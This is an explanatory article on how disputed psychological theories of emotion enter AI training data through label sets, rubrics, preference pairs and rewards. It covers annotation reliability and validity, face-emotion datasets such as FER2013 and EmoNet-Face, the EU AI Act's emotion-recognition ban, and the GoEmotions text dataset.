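# Contested psychological theories in AI training data

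## How a psychological theory becomes training data

Training data is the material from which an AI system learns: texts, images or recordings, often with a human judgment attached to each. When the judgment concerns somebody's state of mind, the people who design the data must decide which emotions, personality traits, moral concerns or signs of distress there are, and what in a face or a text counts as evidence for them. Psychology offers several sets of categories, each belonging to a theory, and psychologists dispute many of these theories. A designer who picks one set takes a side in any dispute about its theory, even if nobody on the project knows about the dispute.

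Anger, extraversion and emotional reliance on a chatbot are constructs, things that exist according to a theory but that nobody observes directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts a person's height, which a ruler measures almost directly, with socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from evidence such as income, education and occupation. Such inferences always rest on assumptions, including when an annotator (a person or model that labels training examples) infers an emotion from a sentence.

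Most chatbots run on a large language model, which first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then shape its behaviour with smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model inputs paired with the outputs they want, which may be whole replies or just labels such as "sadness", and adjust it until it reproduces those outputs. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce responses like the preferred ones more often. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own responses, some procedure gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

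### One message, four points of entry

A fictitious user types this into a chatbot at four in the morning: "I'm fine, honestly. Third night of no sleep. My sister keeps calling and I let it ring. You're the only one I can tell." A psychological theory can enter the training data at four points between this message and the chatbot's reply.

**The label set.** Suppose the developers want a classifier that detects emotion in messages. They give annotators a fixed list of labels consisting of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and "neutral". The six emotions come from basic emotion theory, the view that a small set of emotions is innate and universal. Most annotators would probably label the message sadness, a few would choose fear, and someone who took the first sentence literally would choose neutral. Nobody can choose loneliness or exhaustion, because neither is on the list. *Emotion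 Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 154 publications on emotion in text and found that most datasets used the categories of Paul Ekman, the psychologist best known for basic emotion theory. It also points out that guilt and loneliness both end up under sadness, though they mean very different things.

A designer who gives annotators a list of emotions assumes that emotions come in separate kinds, that the list names the right ones, and that a stranger can tell from four sentences which one the writer is feeling. The label may also describe something other than what the writer feels. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes what a writer feels, what the writer is trying to convey and what a reader perceives, and notes that annotators who did not write the text usually label what a reader perceives.

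A reader's label can differ widely from what the writer felt. In one study, crowdworkers described events that had caused them a particular emotion, and other people read the descriptions and guessed the emotion. There were 6,600 descriptions, and five readers each relabelled 1,200 of them, according to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025). One participant wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Readers mostly took this for sadness, but the writer had felt proud. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) traces the misreading to how people pictured the situation, since the sad interpretation goes with having no control over events and the proud one with being in control.

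Developers can use a rubric to score the chatbot's replies against written criteria. A grader, human or model, might award points for "recognises the user's distress" and deduct them for "encourages emotional reliance". The grader must first decide whether the user is in distress, even though the message opens with a denial. The rubric's designer has therefore assumed that distress shows in wording, that a claim to be fine can be a symptom of it, and that the grader will know when it is. One grader might read the message's last sentence, "You're the only one I can tell", as the start of an unhealthy attachment, while another might see a person who is at least telling someone. The criterion about reliance builds in the first reading, which depends on some theory of what healthy attachment looks like.

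A preference pair records which of two replies an annotator judged better. Suppose a user writes at four in the morning about being unable to sleep. One reply is warm and invites the user to keep talking. The other is shorter, asks whether the user's sister knows about the sleepless nights, and suggests calling her back in the morning. The record of the annotator's choice need not contain any psychological terms, which makes the theory harder to spot than in a label set. The designer has still assumed that the annotator has a settled preference, that a single click reveals it, and that the reply that appeals to a rested stranger is the one that would help the user at that hour.

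Any of these judgments can be turned into a numerical reward for reinforcement learning. Developers can use the rubric total, or train a separate reward model to predict which reply annotators would prefer. They can also have a second language model play the distressed user and report a mood score after every reply. If the score rises from 30 to 45 after the warm reply but only to 34 after the one about the sister, training will push the chatbot towards warmth. This is the right push only if mood is a single quantity, its change within one conversation is what matters, and the simulated user responds roughly as a person would. Mistakes do more harm here than in a label set. A mislabelled message is one bad example among many, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps producing whatever raises the reward, including replies that raise it only because the measure is faulty.

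### The theory and the evidence are separate choices

At each of these points the designer decides what an emotion is and which observable thing will stand in for it, two decisions that are easy to mistake for one. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) is an early statement of this distinction. It classifies AI systems for emotion by their conceptual models and their proxy data, and examines how the two combine. Stark and Hoey find three broad groups of models, as summarised in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)* (Royer, 2021). These treat emotions as felt states, as evaluations directed at something in the world, or as built-in motives that drive behaviour. Basic emotion theory belongs to the third group. The proxies include facial expressions, blood flow, tone of voice, behaviour over time, and written signs such as emojis.

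The example of the sleepless user shows why it is useful to separate the theory from the proxy. A designer can keep the six categories and change the proxy, inferring the category from a voice recording or the hour of the night instead of the words, or keep the words and change the theory. Under a dimensional theory of emotion, annotators give numerical ratings, typically for valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is), and the message might score low on both. Under appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluation of a situation, annotators would instead record whether the writer seems to feel responsible for what is happening or able to control it. Each combination of theory and proxy yields a different dataset and can fail in different ways. For example, a poor proxy can produce wrong labels even when the theory is sound.

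Stark and Hoey advise against taking computer scientists at their word that their models of emotion "can produce ground truth about human emotions". Their advice is supported by the fact that two reasons for basic emotion theory's popularity have nothing to do with whether it is true. Labelled data is expensive, and Mohammad attributes the theory's appeal partly to the small number of categories it requires. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, adds that Ekman's experiments asked people to match a photograph of a face to a label from a short list, a task that engineers could turn directly into an objective for machine learning.

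*The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, a conference abstract (Stark and Hoey, 2019), raises the further worry that a model that claims to describe emotional expression also gains the power to prescribe it, because people change how they express themselves to fit the model. A user who gets a helpline number every time they write "I'm fine" may well stop writing it.

### Reliability, validity and what agreement can show

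Any measurement of a construct can be judged by its reliability, which is whether repeating it gives the same result, and its construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a failure of reliability with a New York teacher whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For validity, they discuss models that select American patients for extra care by predicting need from the cost of each patient's past care. Hospitals can record costs reliably, but people with poor access to doctors run up lower costs than equally sick people with good access, so the models were measuring spending rather than need. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

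Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as "always a matter of degree", and a team supports it with several kinds of evidence. For a distress score on chat messages, the team could ask whether the score covers everything distress includes, whether it rises and falls with scores on an established questionnaire, whether it stays the same when the writer is only tired or is writing in a second language, and whether it predicts anything, such as seeking help later.

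What annotation teams mostly check is agreement. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who label at random will still coincide some of the time. The usual correction for a pair of annotators is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators agree less often than they would by chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 messages into "distress" and "no distress". They agree on 80, and each uses the two labels equally often. They would agree on half the messages by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each annotator instead labels only 15 messages as distress and they still agree on 80, chance agreement rises to 0.745, because both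 choose "no distress" for 85 messages, and kappa drops to about 0.22. James warns that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when labels are this unbalanced, and serious distress is likely to be rare in most collections of chat messages.

A high kappa shows only that the annotators chose the same labels. Suppose guidelines told annotators to apply the label "suppressed anger" whenever a message says "fine" and contains no exclamation mark. Kappa would be close to 1 and every annotator would give the sleepless user that label, but it would measure vocabulary and punctuation. Real guidelines are less crude, but they can fail in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators can agree while they all misread the concept, share a flawed assumption or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Hiring more annotators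 doesn't fix this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, gives the textbook distinction that random errors concern reliability and systematic errors concern validity. Averaging over many annotators reduces random error but doesn't correct a shared misreading.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from studies that asked the writers themselves. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. Six human outsiders and five language models then labelled each post. Their agreement with the writers' labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, and they matched the writers somewhat better,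 but still within that modest range. A team that looked only at agreement among the models would have overestimated the quality of its labels. Some of the worst mismatches came from writers who chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional cues. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports similarly weak agreement between participants' own labels and outsiders' labels in customer-service conversations, about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

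Self-reports are also uncertain, since, as Li and colleagues concede, nobody else can verify whether an author's label matches what the author felt. But reliability can mislead even without self-reports. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one automatic judge of summaries with two panels of human raters. Both panels were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, yet the judge looked strongly validated against one and uncorrelated with the other. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not establish which panel, if either, was right. Still, the developers could not have learned from any reliability figure that the choice of panel mattered so much.

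Low agreement between annotators is also ambiguous. The standard statistical model treats each label as a true value plus error, with one true value per message. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) also describes a version in which the true label may differ between annotators, as it plausibly does for hate speech or sentiment. If one annotator sees fear in a message and another sees sadness, at least one of them is wrong under the standard model, but both may be right under the second. A designer who takes the majority vote adopts the standard model and so also makes an assumption about minds.

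### Three disputes

Arguments over data of this kind tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether a theory is true of people is a question for psychology and neuroscience. For example, sadness may be an inborn state with its own typical expression, or the brain may assemble it from bodily feeling and learned concepts. Careful annotation guidelines cannot settle which account is correct.

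Whether a theory is correct is a separate question from whether a test or label set measures what the theory names. Someone can accept every claim of basic emotion theory and still doubt that a stranger who reads four sentences and ticks "sadness" has identified sadness. Mohammad rejects much of basic emotion theory but still thinks it sensible for some projects to label joy, guilt or fear, because people use those words to talk about their feelings. Such labels record how people speak and don't assume the theory is true. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction in debates about fairness, separating disputes over what a construct is from disputes over how to measure it once people agree on what it is. They regard disputes over what fairness is as disputes about values. Evidence can do more to resolve disputes about emotion or personality, though a construct like "unhealthy reliance" has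 values built into it.

A chatbot can fill in a personality questionnaire and receive a score for extraversion, but the evidence that the questionnaire works comes from people, who also show extraversion in daily life. That evidence may not carry over to a language model. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) observes that moving a concept from human testing to language technology takes a subjective "translation step". For example, some researchers had treated different measures of a model's bias as the counterpart of different human raters, and so spoke of inter-rater reliability, whereas the paper would call the same comparison a test of validity. Specialists can likewise disagree about what counts as a personality trait in a model.

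Some of these theories are much more contested than others. Mohammad describes the claims that some emotions are universal and that they have a fixed link to facial expressions as discredited or in question. The open issues he lists for appraisal theory are narrower, such as whether an emotion can arise without any appraisal. In personality research, the Big Five, which describes people by five traits, has greater validity than the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into types. Psychologists criticise Myers-Briggs because the same person can get a different result on a second try. Language researchers still used it, partly because they could easily collect labelled examples through hashtags, according to Klinger, and the test's weaknesses affected the robustness of the models trained on those examples.

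## Face images labelled with basic emotions

A face dataset pairs photographs with labels such as "anger" or "surprise", and a classifier trained on it learns to label new photographs. Designers took the usual labels from basic emotion theory, along with the assumption that a face alone is enough to choose among them. Psychologists have criticised this assumption more strongly than any other part of the theory, and have collected considerable data on how people move their faces when they feel emotions.

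### Two theories of the angry face

Paul Ekman developed basic emotion theory from cross-cultural research that began in the 1960s. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on emotional expression, explains that the theory treats more complex emotions as combinations of the six basic ones. Each of the six has a prototype, a core pattern of facial movements. In anger, the brows draw together, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Ekman and his supporters expect expressions to vary from the prototype, because people leave movements out, add others, and mask their feelings to obey display rules, a culture's norms about who may show what to whom. But the theory holds that the prototype is regular enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face.

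Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, developed the theory of constructed emotion as an alternative to basic emotion theory. It holds that the brain makes each instance of anger from signals inside the body, concepts learned from a culture, and the situation at hand. An angry person may scowl at a rival, smile at a manager or go still in front of a child, and according to the theory, anger has no single true expression that these disguise. The psychologist James Russell had earlier argued that faces mainly convey valence and arousal. Much of the case against basic emotion theory still comes from Russell's criticism of Ekman's methods in the 1990s.

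Both sides expect facial expressions to vary. Ekman's side treats the variation as added to a fixed core, while Barrett's side treats it as the way emotions normally work. Whether a photograph of a face has a correct emotion label depends on which side is right.

Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Remote groups matter because they have had little chance to learn Western expressions from films or visitors. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews these studies in detail. In the largest, 189 adults and 130 children heard a short story about an emotional event and picked the matching face from two or three photographs. They mostly picked the face the theory predicted. Ekman also asked Fore participants to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. He had videotapes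 of nine of them, and 34 American students watched these and chose from six emotions, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

Critics of the photograph task argue that participants could choose the expected face without recognising the emotion. Someone who hears a sad story and sees a smile and a frown can rule out the smile. A study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, tested this by varying the wrong answers. Participants chose the expected face more often than chance only when the alternative differed from it in pleasantness. The instructions may also have affected the answers. Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman, later wrote that when Fore participants described a face with a remark such as "she is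 just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead.

Later studies have mostly failed to support Ekman's claim of universal recognition. Barrett and colleagues list ten experiments since 2008 on emotion perception in small, remote societies. They judge that, for emotions other than happiness, two gave weak support for universal recognition and eight gave none. Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while the theory assigns it to fear.

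The theory predicts people's answers much better in industrialised countries. A 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 experiments with more than 22,000 people, who usually matched posed faces to the expected words, most reliably when the faces came from their own culture. Lisa Feldman Barrett, writing for general readers, says Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time. But 95% of the studies in the meta-analysis gave participants a list of words to choose from. Russell showed that changing the list could get people to agree that a frown expressed fear. When participants supply their own words, agreement falls to weak or moderate. Annotators who label photographs from a list do much the same task as participants who were given one, so their agreement also depends partly on which words are listed.

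Ekman's successors have changed the theory in response. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepts that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotional experience. Keltner, Alan Cowen (a psychologist who has worked at Berkeley and Google) and their colleagues argue that there are more than 20 distinct expressions, which involve the voice and body as well as the face. In a public reply to Barrett on Paul Ekman's website, Ekman and Keltner add that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, an evolutionary account, goes further and argues that an emotion can have evolved without a facial expression, since showing a feeling to others sometimes does more harm than good. Its examples of emotions that seem to lack a distinctive facial expression include jealousy,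 envy and regret. This is a good defence of the claim that emotions evolved, but it doesn't help anyone labelling photographs, who needs each emotion to have a recognisable facial expression.

### How often people scowl when angry

Most of this evidence concerns what observers see in a face. Barrett and colleagues also reviewed evidence on what people's faces do when they are angry or afraid. They tested what they call the common view, that a distinctive pattern of facial movements reveals each of Ekman's six emotions. They state that their review is not a verdict on Ekman's theory, which allows for more variation than the common view.

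"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (Barrett et al., 2019) sets four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face. The facial pattern must appear most of the time when people feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely when they don't (specificity). Both results must hold across situations and populations (generalisability). There must also be independent evidence that the person is in that emotional state (validity). The paper follows earlier researchers in treating rates of 70 to 90% as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak.

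The most complete meta-analysis they report combines 76 studies and 4,487 participants. Across the six emotions, the predicted face appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% by emotion. For anger, where the predicted face is a scowl, Barrett put the figure at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett's later article *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, which Pocket republished, gives about 35%, but this includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl.

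Specificity is harder to judge than reliability, because most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry, but it matters at least as much. Suppose a camera records 2,000 clips of call-centre staff, who are angry in 100 of them. They scowl in 25% of the angry clips and in 5% of the rest, perhaps because they are concentrating. That gives 25 angry scowls and 95 others, so only 21% of the 120 scowls come from anger. Software that labels every scowl as anger would be wrong about four times in five, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry clips. Even if staff scowled in 80% of the angry clips, fewer than half of all scowls would come from anger (80 of 175).

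Ekman's supporters can answer that adults hide the prototypical expression because of display rules. Infants offer a test, since they can't control their faces to suit social rules. In one study, researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds, expecting this to make them angry. The infants made the predicted angry face 24% of the time, while 54% of them made the face that the theory assigns to surprise. This suggests that much of the variation exists before children learn display rules, although the infants may have felt something other than anger.

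That doubt applies to the whole literature, and I think it is the best reply to the low percentages. Barrett and colleagues themselves point out that no bodily or neural measure reliably identifies anger, so researchers have to rely on participants' reports or on their own expectation that an event will cause a given emotion. If an experiment fails to make people angry, they will not scowl, and the measured rate will be too low. Better experiments might therefore raise the 22%. But this argument does not support the labels in a face dataset, because its designers usually have no information about the person's state beyond the picture.

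Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to justify inferring an emotion from the face. They recommend that researchers describe the movement instead, writing "scowl" rather than "expression of anger".

### What the labels in FER2013 and AffectNet record

FER2013 and AffectNet are two widely used datasets of face images labelled with basic emotions. Pierre-Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built FER2013 for a machine-learning contest in 2013. They searched Google Images for 184 emotion-related keywords, such as "enraged" and "blissful", combined with words for age, gender and ethnicity. Software cropped the faces, human checkers removed images that they thought had the wrong label, and the designers sorted the keywords into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. The dataset contains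 35,887 greyscale images, each 48 pixels square.

Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor published AffectNet in 2017. They entered 1,250 emotion-related terms in six languages into three search engines and collected about a million face images. Twelve annotators labelled about 450,000 of these, choosing among Ekman's six emotions, contempt and neutral, and also scored valence and arousal. AffectNet therefore applies two theories to the same photographs, with categories from Ekman's tradition and dimensions from Russell's. Nearly every image has only one annotator's label. Two annotators both labelled a sample of 36,000 images and chose the same category for about 61% of them.

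Nobody asked the people photographed in either dataset what they felt. A face in FER2013 is labelled angry because a search engine linked the picture to a word for anger, probably through a caption or nearby text, and a checker did not reject it. Many such pictures are likely to be posed, since a photographer who wants to sell an image of anger will ask for a scowl. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces match the predicted patterns considerably better than spontaneous ones do, so a search for emotion words will tend to return faces that fit the theory.

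A classifier that scores 73% on FER2013 has predicted the dataset's label for 73% of the test images. This is a good result, because the images are tiny and people match only about 65% of the labels. It shows that the labels follow visible patterns that a model can learn. That may be enough for a company that wants to sort stock photographs by the emotion they are meant to convey.

A classifier's test score measures how often it matches the dataset's labels. It does not show how often the classifier is right about what somebody feels, because the test contains no information about that. This is still true if the classifier outscores people. If people match the labels 65% of the time and a model matches them 73% of the time, the model has learned more about how this dataset was labelled, including the quirks of the labelling. More images collected in the same way would improve the prediction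 of the labels but would not make the labels more accurate.

Designers could instead label facial movements. The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, describes a face by numbered muscle actions, such as 4 for lowered brows, without interpreting them. Trained coders reach agreement of about 0.80 on individual actions. But the labels are slow and expensive to produce, and in a 2017 contest software was less than 83% accurate on everyday pictures, compared with more than 90% under laboratory conditions. The labels also don't identify who is angry, which customers usually want to know.

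### Six million videos and one group of raters

Some recent evidence for universal expressions comes from a model trained on emotion labels. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues asked whether people around the world make similar faces in similar situations. The team used machine learning because studying everyday expressions by hand would have meant going through millions of hours of footage, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021).

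Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes a study in which English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and gave 273,599 ratings using emotion-related labels. The researchers trained a neural network on these ratings to assign 16 labels, such as amusement, awe, pain and triumph, to patterns of facial movement. A second network classified three million other videos from 144 countries into 653 types of situation, including weddings and weight lifting. The researchers then measured how strongly each expression was associated with each situation in 12 regions of the world.

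The regions resembled one another closely. Faces that the network labelled "amusement" were associated with practical jokes in every region, and "pain" with weight lifting. According to Cowen and colleagues, 70% of the associations between expressions and situations were preserved across the 12 regions. The second network might have used people's faces to identify the situation, so the team repeated the analysis on another three million videos with a network that inferred the situation only from titles and descriptions. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker, which Cowen attributes to text being a less accurate guide to what a video shows.

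Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, objects that the raters' beliefs became part of the measuring instrument. All the raters came from one country, and they had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl". If they believed that a certain face expresses triumph, the network learned to label that face as triumph everywhere, including in countries where people might call it something else or not treat it as a category at all. The network also had no label for expressions the raters didn't recognise. On this view, results from a network trained on such labels cannot show that its categories are universal.

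I think this objection succeeds against one claim, but not against the claim that the same types of face go with the same situations across regions. Suppose the researchers had replaced the 16 emotion words with nonsense syllables after training. The faces the network labelled "dax" would still go with practical jokes in Brazil, Egypt and Japan. The raters in India had no influence on who made which face at a practical joke in Brazil. If the 16 types were arbitrary groupings that made sense only to the raters, they would be unlikely to match the same situations in region after region. This is the best reply to the objection, and it holds whatever the raters believed. It also fits Cowen's limited claim that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements".

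The study doesn't establish whether the expression given the nonsense label "dax" is amusement, politeness or a habit of people who know they are on camera. It also doesn't show that there are 16 types of expression rather than 8 or 40, since the number came from the labels. Sorting the same faces by another scheme, such as who is trying to impress whom, might produce equally stable associations. The 70% figure describes links between expression types and situations, not the share of people at a wedding who make the same face or how often a face reveals a feeling.

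Public statements about the study have been less careful. Keltner told Anwar, a writer at UC Berkeley, that it "supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans". The results are compatible with that theory, but also with Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. If people fit their faces to the situation, and much of the world now shares weddings, weight rooms and football, her theory would also predict similar faces in similar situations. Research on judo fighters, cited by Barrett and colleagues, suggests how this might work. Winners' smiles depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

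To distinguish between the two theories, researchers would need labels from people in many cultures who chose their own words, and some evidence of what the filmed people felt. Hume AI's *Publication in iScience* describes a later study of what facial expressions mean in different cultures, with examples from India, South Africa, Venezuela, the United States, Ethiopia and China. The study addresses the objection about a single group of raters, but it still concerns what people see in a face. Hume AI, which Cowen founded, sells software that measures expressions.

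### Forty categories from a rival theory

Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) appeal to the theory of constructed emotion in presenting their face dataset in *EmoNet-Face*. They criticise earlier datasets for covering only a few emotions and for using labels that no experts had checked. Their dataset has 40 categories, including bitterness, longing, fatigue and intoxication, and they say they do not claim that these are biologically universal. To create the categories, they scanned the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions* and had GPT-4 extract the nouns for emotions. Psychologists and researchers then helped them group 170 terms into the 40 categories.

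The team created all the faces with image generators, asking for close-ups of people who seemed to feel a given emotion. One prompt requested a 70-year-old woman with a "strong facial expression of triumph, superiority". This let them balance age, gender and ethnicity far better than a web search would, and it avoided using strangers' photographs. But the generated people have no emotions, so the images can only show what the generator learned to associate with each emotion word, presumably from captioned pictures. This is a stronger form of the problem with FER2013's search terms, because the emotion word is now used to create the face rather than to find it.

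The labels in the largest part of the collection are even more circular. A version of Google's Gemini model labelled all 203,201 images in this part. For categories that Gemini rarely assigned, such as infatuation, the team generated more images from prompts that named the emotion, then told Gemini that the picture might show it. Gemini then gave the emotion a score above zero about half the time.

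Annotators with a background in psychology rated the benchmark's 2,500 images, with four of them scoring each image from 0 to 7 on all 40 emotions. They rarely agreed. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.20 between pairs of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, although their own analysis sets the threshold for acceptable agreement at 0.67. Alpha was 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger, but it was slightly negative for interest, concentration and contemplation, which means annotators agreed on those no better than chance.

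Carelessness was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Three annotators who repeated some of their work gave the same answers 85 to 96% of the time. These raw percentages aren't comparable with alpha, but they suggest that individual experts had fairly stable views that differed from their colleagues'. Schuhmann and colleagues think ambiguous images caused most of the disagreement. They recommend estimating a spread of plausible emotions for each face instead of a single answer, which is closer to Barrett's theory than anything in FER2013.

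Low agreement among the human experts also weakens the paper's main result, that a model trained on the data performs at their level, because that level is a low standard. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The dataset departs from the theory of constructed emotion most clearly in its treatment of context. In that theory, people make sense of a face partly from its surroundings. Schuhmann and colleagues consider the effect of surroundings on how viewers read a face a flaw in earlier datasets, and they prompted the image generators for neutral backgrounds. They acknowledge this conflict among the paper's limitations, writing that the lack of context limits both people and models.

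*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau and colleagues, 2021) examines photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Participants also rated the photographs differently depending on whether they saw the scenario. A dataset labelled from the photographs alone would not show this difference.

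A fixed label on a picture without context is compatible with the theory of constructed emotion if it describes viewers' judgments, as in "Three of four psychologists saw some anger in this face, on a blank background, when given 40 words to choose from." The label "This person is angry" is incompatible with the theory, which holds that a face alone isn't enough to establish what someone feels. A longer list of emotions lets viewers express finer distinctions, but it doesn't tell them what situation the person was in. In practice, the information about viewers is rarely kept, because a model trained on these labels outputs the word "anger" and a score, and the people who use the model take that to be about the person on the screen.

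### Microsoft's withdrawal and the European ban

Some institutions have acted on the criticism. Barrett and colleagues record that in 2018 Microsoft used its website to advertise software that detected eight states in a face, including neutral. Microsoft described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The eight were the same as AffectNet's. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its general face-analysis service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. The company cited privacy, the lack of agreement on what emotions are, and the difficulty of generalising the link between faces and feelings across regions and groups of people. It kept the option of using the technology in accessibility tools for blind people.

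The European Union went further with its AI Act, which bans systems in workplaces and educational institutions that infer emotions from biometric data, such as face images or voice recordings. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

Recital 44 of the Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and names three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues list the same three in the same order and almost the same words. The recital also mentions intrusion into people's rights and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. These two concerns would remain even if the technology worked, and they explain the scope of the ban better than the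 science does. The scientific objection to treating a scowl as a sign of anger applies equally in a shop, which the ban does not cover, and in an office, which it does.

The ban exempts systems for medical and safety purposes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes, and it appears not to cover the inference of intentions. The medical exemption is hard to reconcile with the scientific argument, since relying on a faulty reading of a face may do more harm in a hospital than in a workplace. One answer is that a clinician can check the reading against other evidence or ask the patient.

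The Act also distinguishes inferring an emotion from detecting a readily apparent expression, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* discusses. Software may report that an employee is smiling, but not that the employee is happy. Barrett and colleagues recommend similar vocabulary to scientists. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, although both are among EmoNet-Face's 40 categories. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, so it doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood only from the words of their emails.

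## Online comments labelled with emotion words

Software that infers a mood from an email or a post learns from text that people have labelled with emotions. One of the best-known such datasets is GoEmotions, which a team mostly from Google Research published in 2020. It contains 58,009 English Reddit comments, and its annotators chose among 27 emotions and "neutral" instead of Ekman's six emotions. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) point out that Ekman's list has only one positive emotion, joy, which is too few for tasks such as analysing customer feedback or improving a chatbot.

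GoEmotions builds on research into the "semantic space" of emotion by Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, who was also a co-author of the dataset. Researchers who take this approach show people a large and varied collection of videos, sounds or faces, ask them to judge each one against dozens of emotion words, and calculate how many emotions can be reliably distinguished from the judgments. They don't decide in advance which emotions are basic. Cowen and Keltner found 27 emotions in reactions to 2,185 short videos. Related studies found 28 in faces, 24 in wordless vocal sounds and 12 in tone of voice.

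The number of emotions identified in these studies comes from the data, but it is limited by the words offered to participants. *Mapping vocal emotion* reports that 12 observers judged each of 2,032 vocal sounds against 30 categories, so the judgments could not have revealed a 31st. A separate group typed in their own answers, which is a useful check, although a drop-down menu suggested matching terms as they typed.

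### From 56 candidates to 27 labels

Nobody had done such a study on written text, so the GoEmotions team assumed that emotions found in video and speech would also appear in writing. They started with emotions from the video study, made sure the list covered Ekman's six emotions, and tried it on 3,000 comments. Raters could type in any emotion they thought was missing. The team revised the list, tried it on another 2,000 comments, and revised it again.

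According to *GoEmotions*, a Google blog post by Alon and Ko (2021), the team that built the dataset of the same name considered 56 emotion categories. It removed emotions that raters rarely chose, and emotions that raters disagreed about because they resembled another emotion or were hard to detect in text. The team removed boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness, added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse, and changed "ecstasy" to "excitement".

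The final labels came from 82 raters, all native English speakers from India. They saw each comment on its own, without its author or forum, and could select several emotions. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more did so if the first three had no label in common.

This pruning limits what anyone can learn from the data. A classifier trained on GoEmotions and run over a million posts will find no boredom or calm, even if the writers were bored or calm. It would have to label an invented comment such as "Sunday again, nothing on, whatever" as neutral, annoyance or disappointment. The data also can't show why a label failed. If raters confuse two emotions because they are so alike, the theory that separates them may be wrong. But calmness may be a real emotion even if raters can't detect it in a short comment, because people seldom put it into words.

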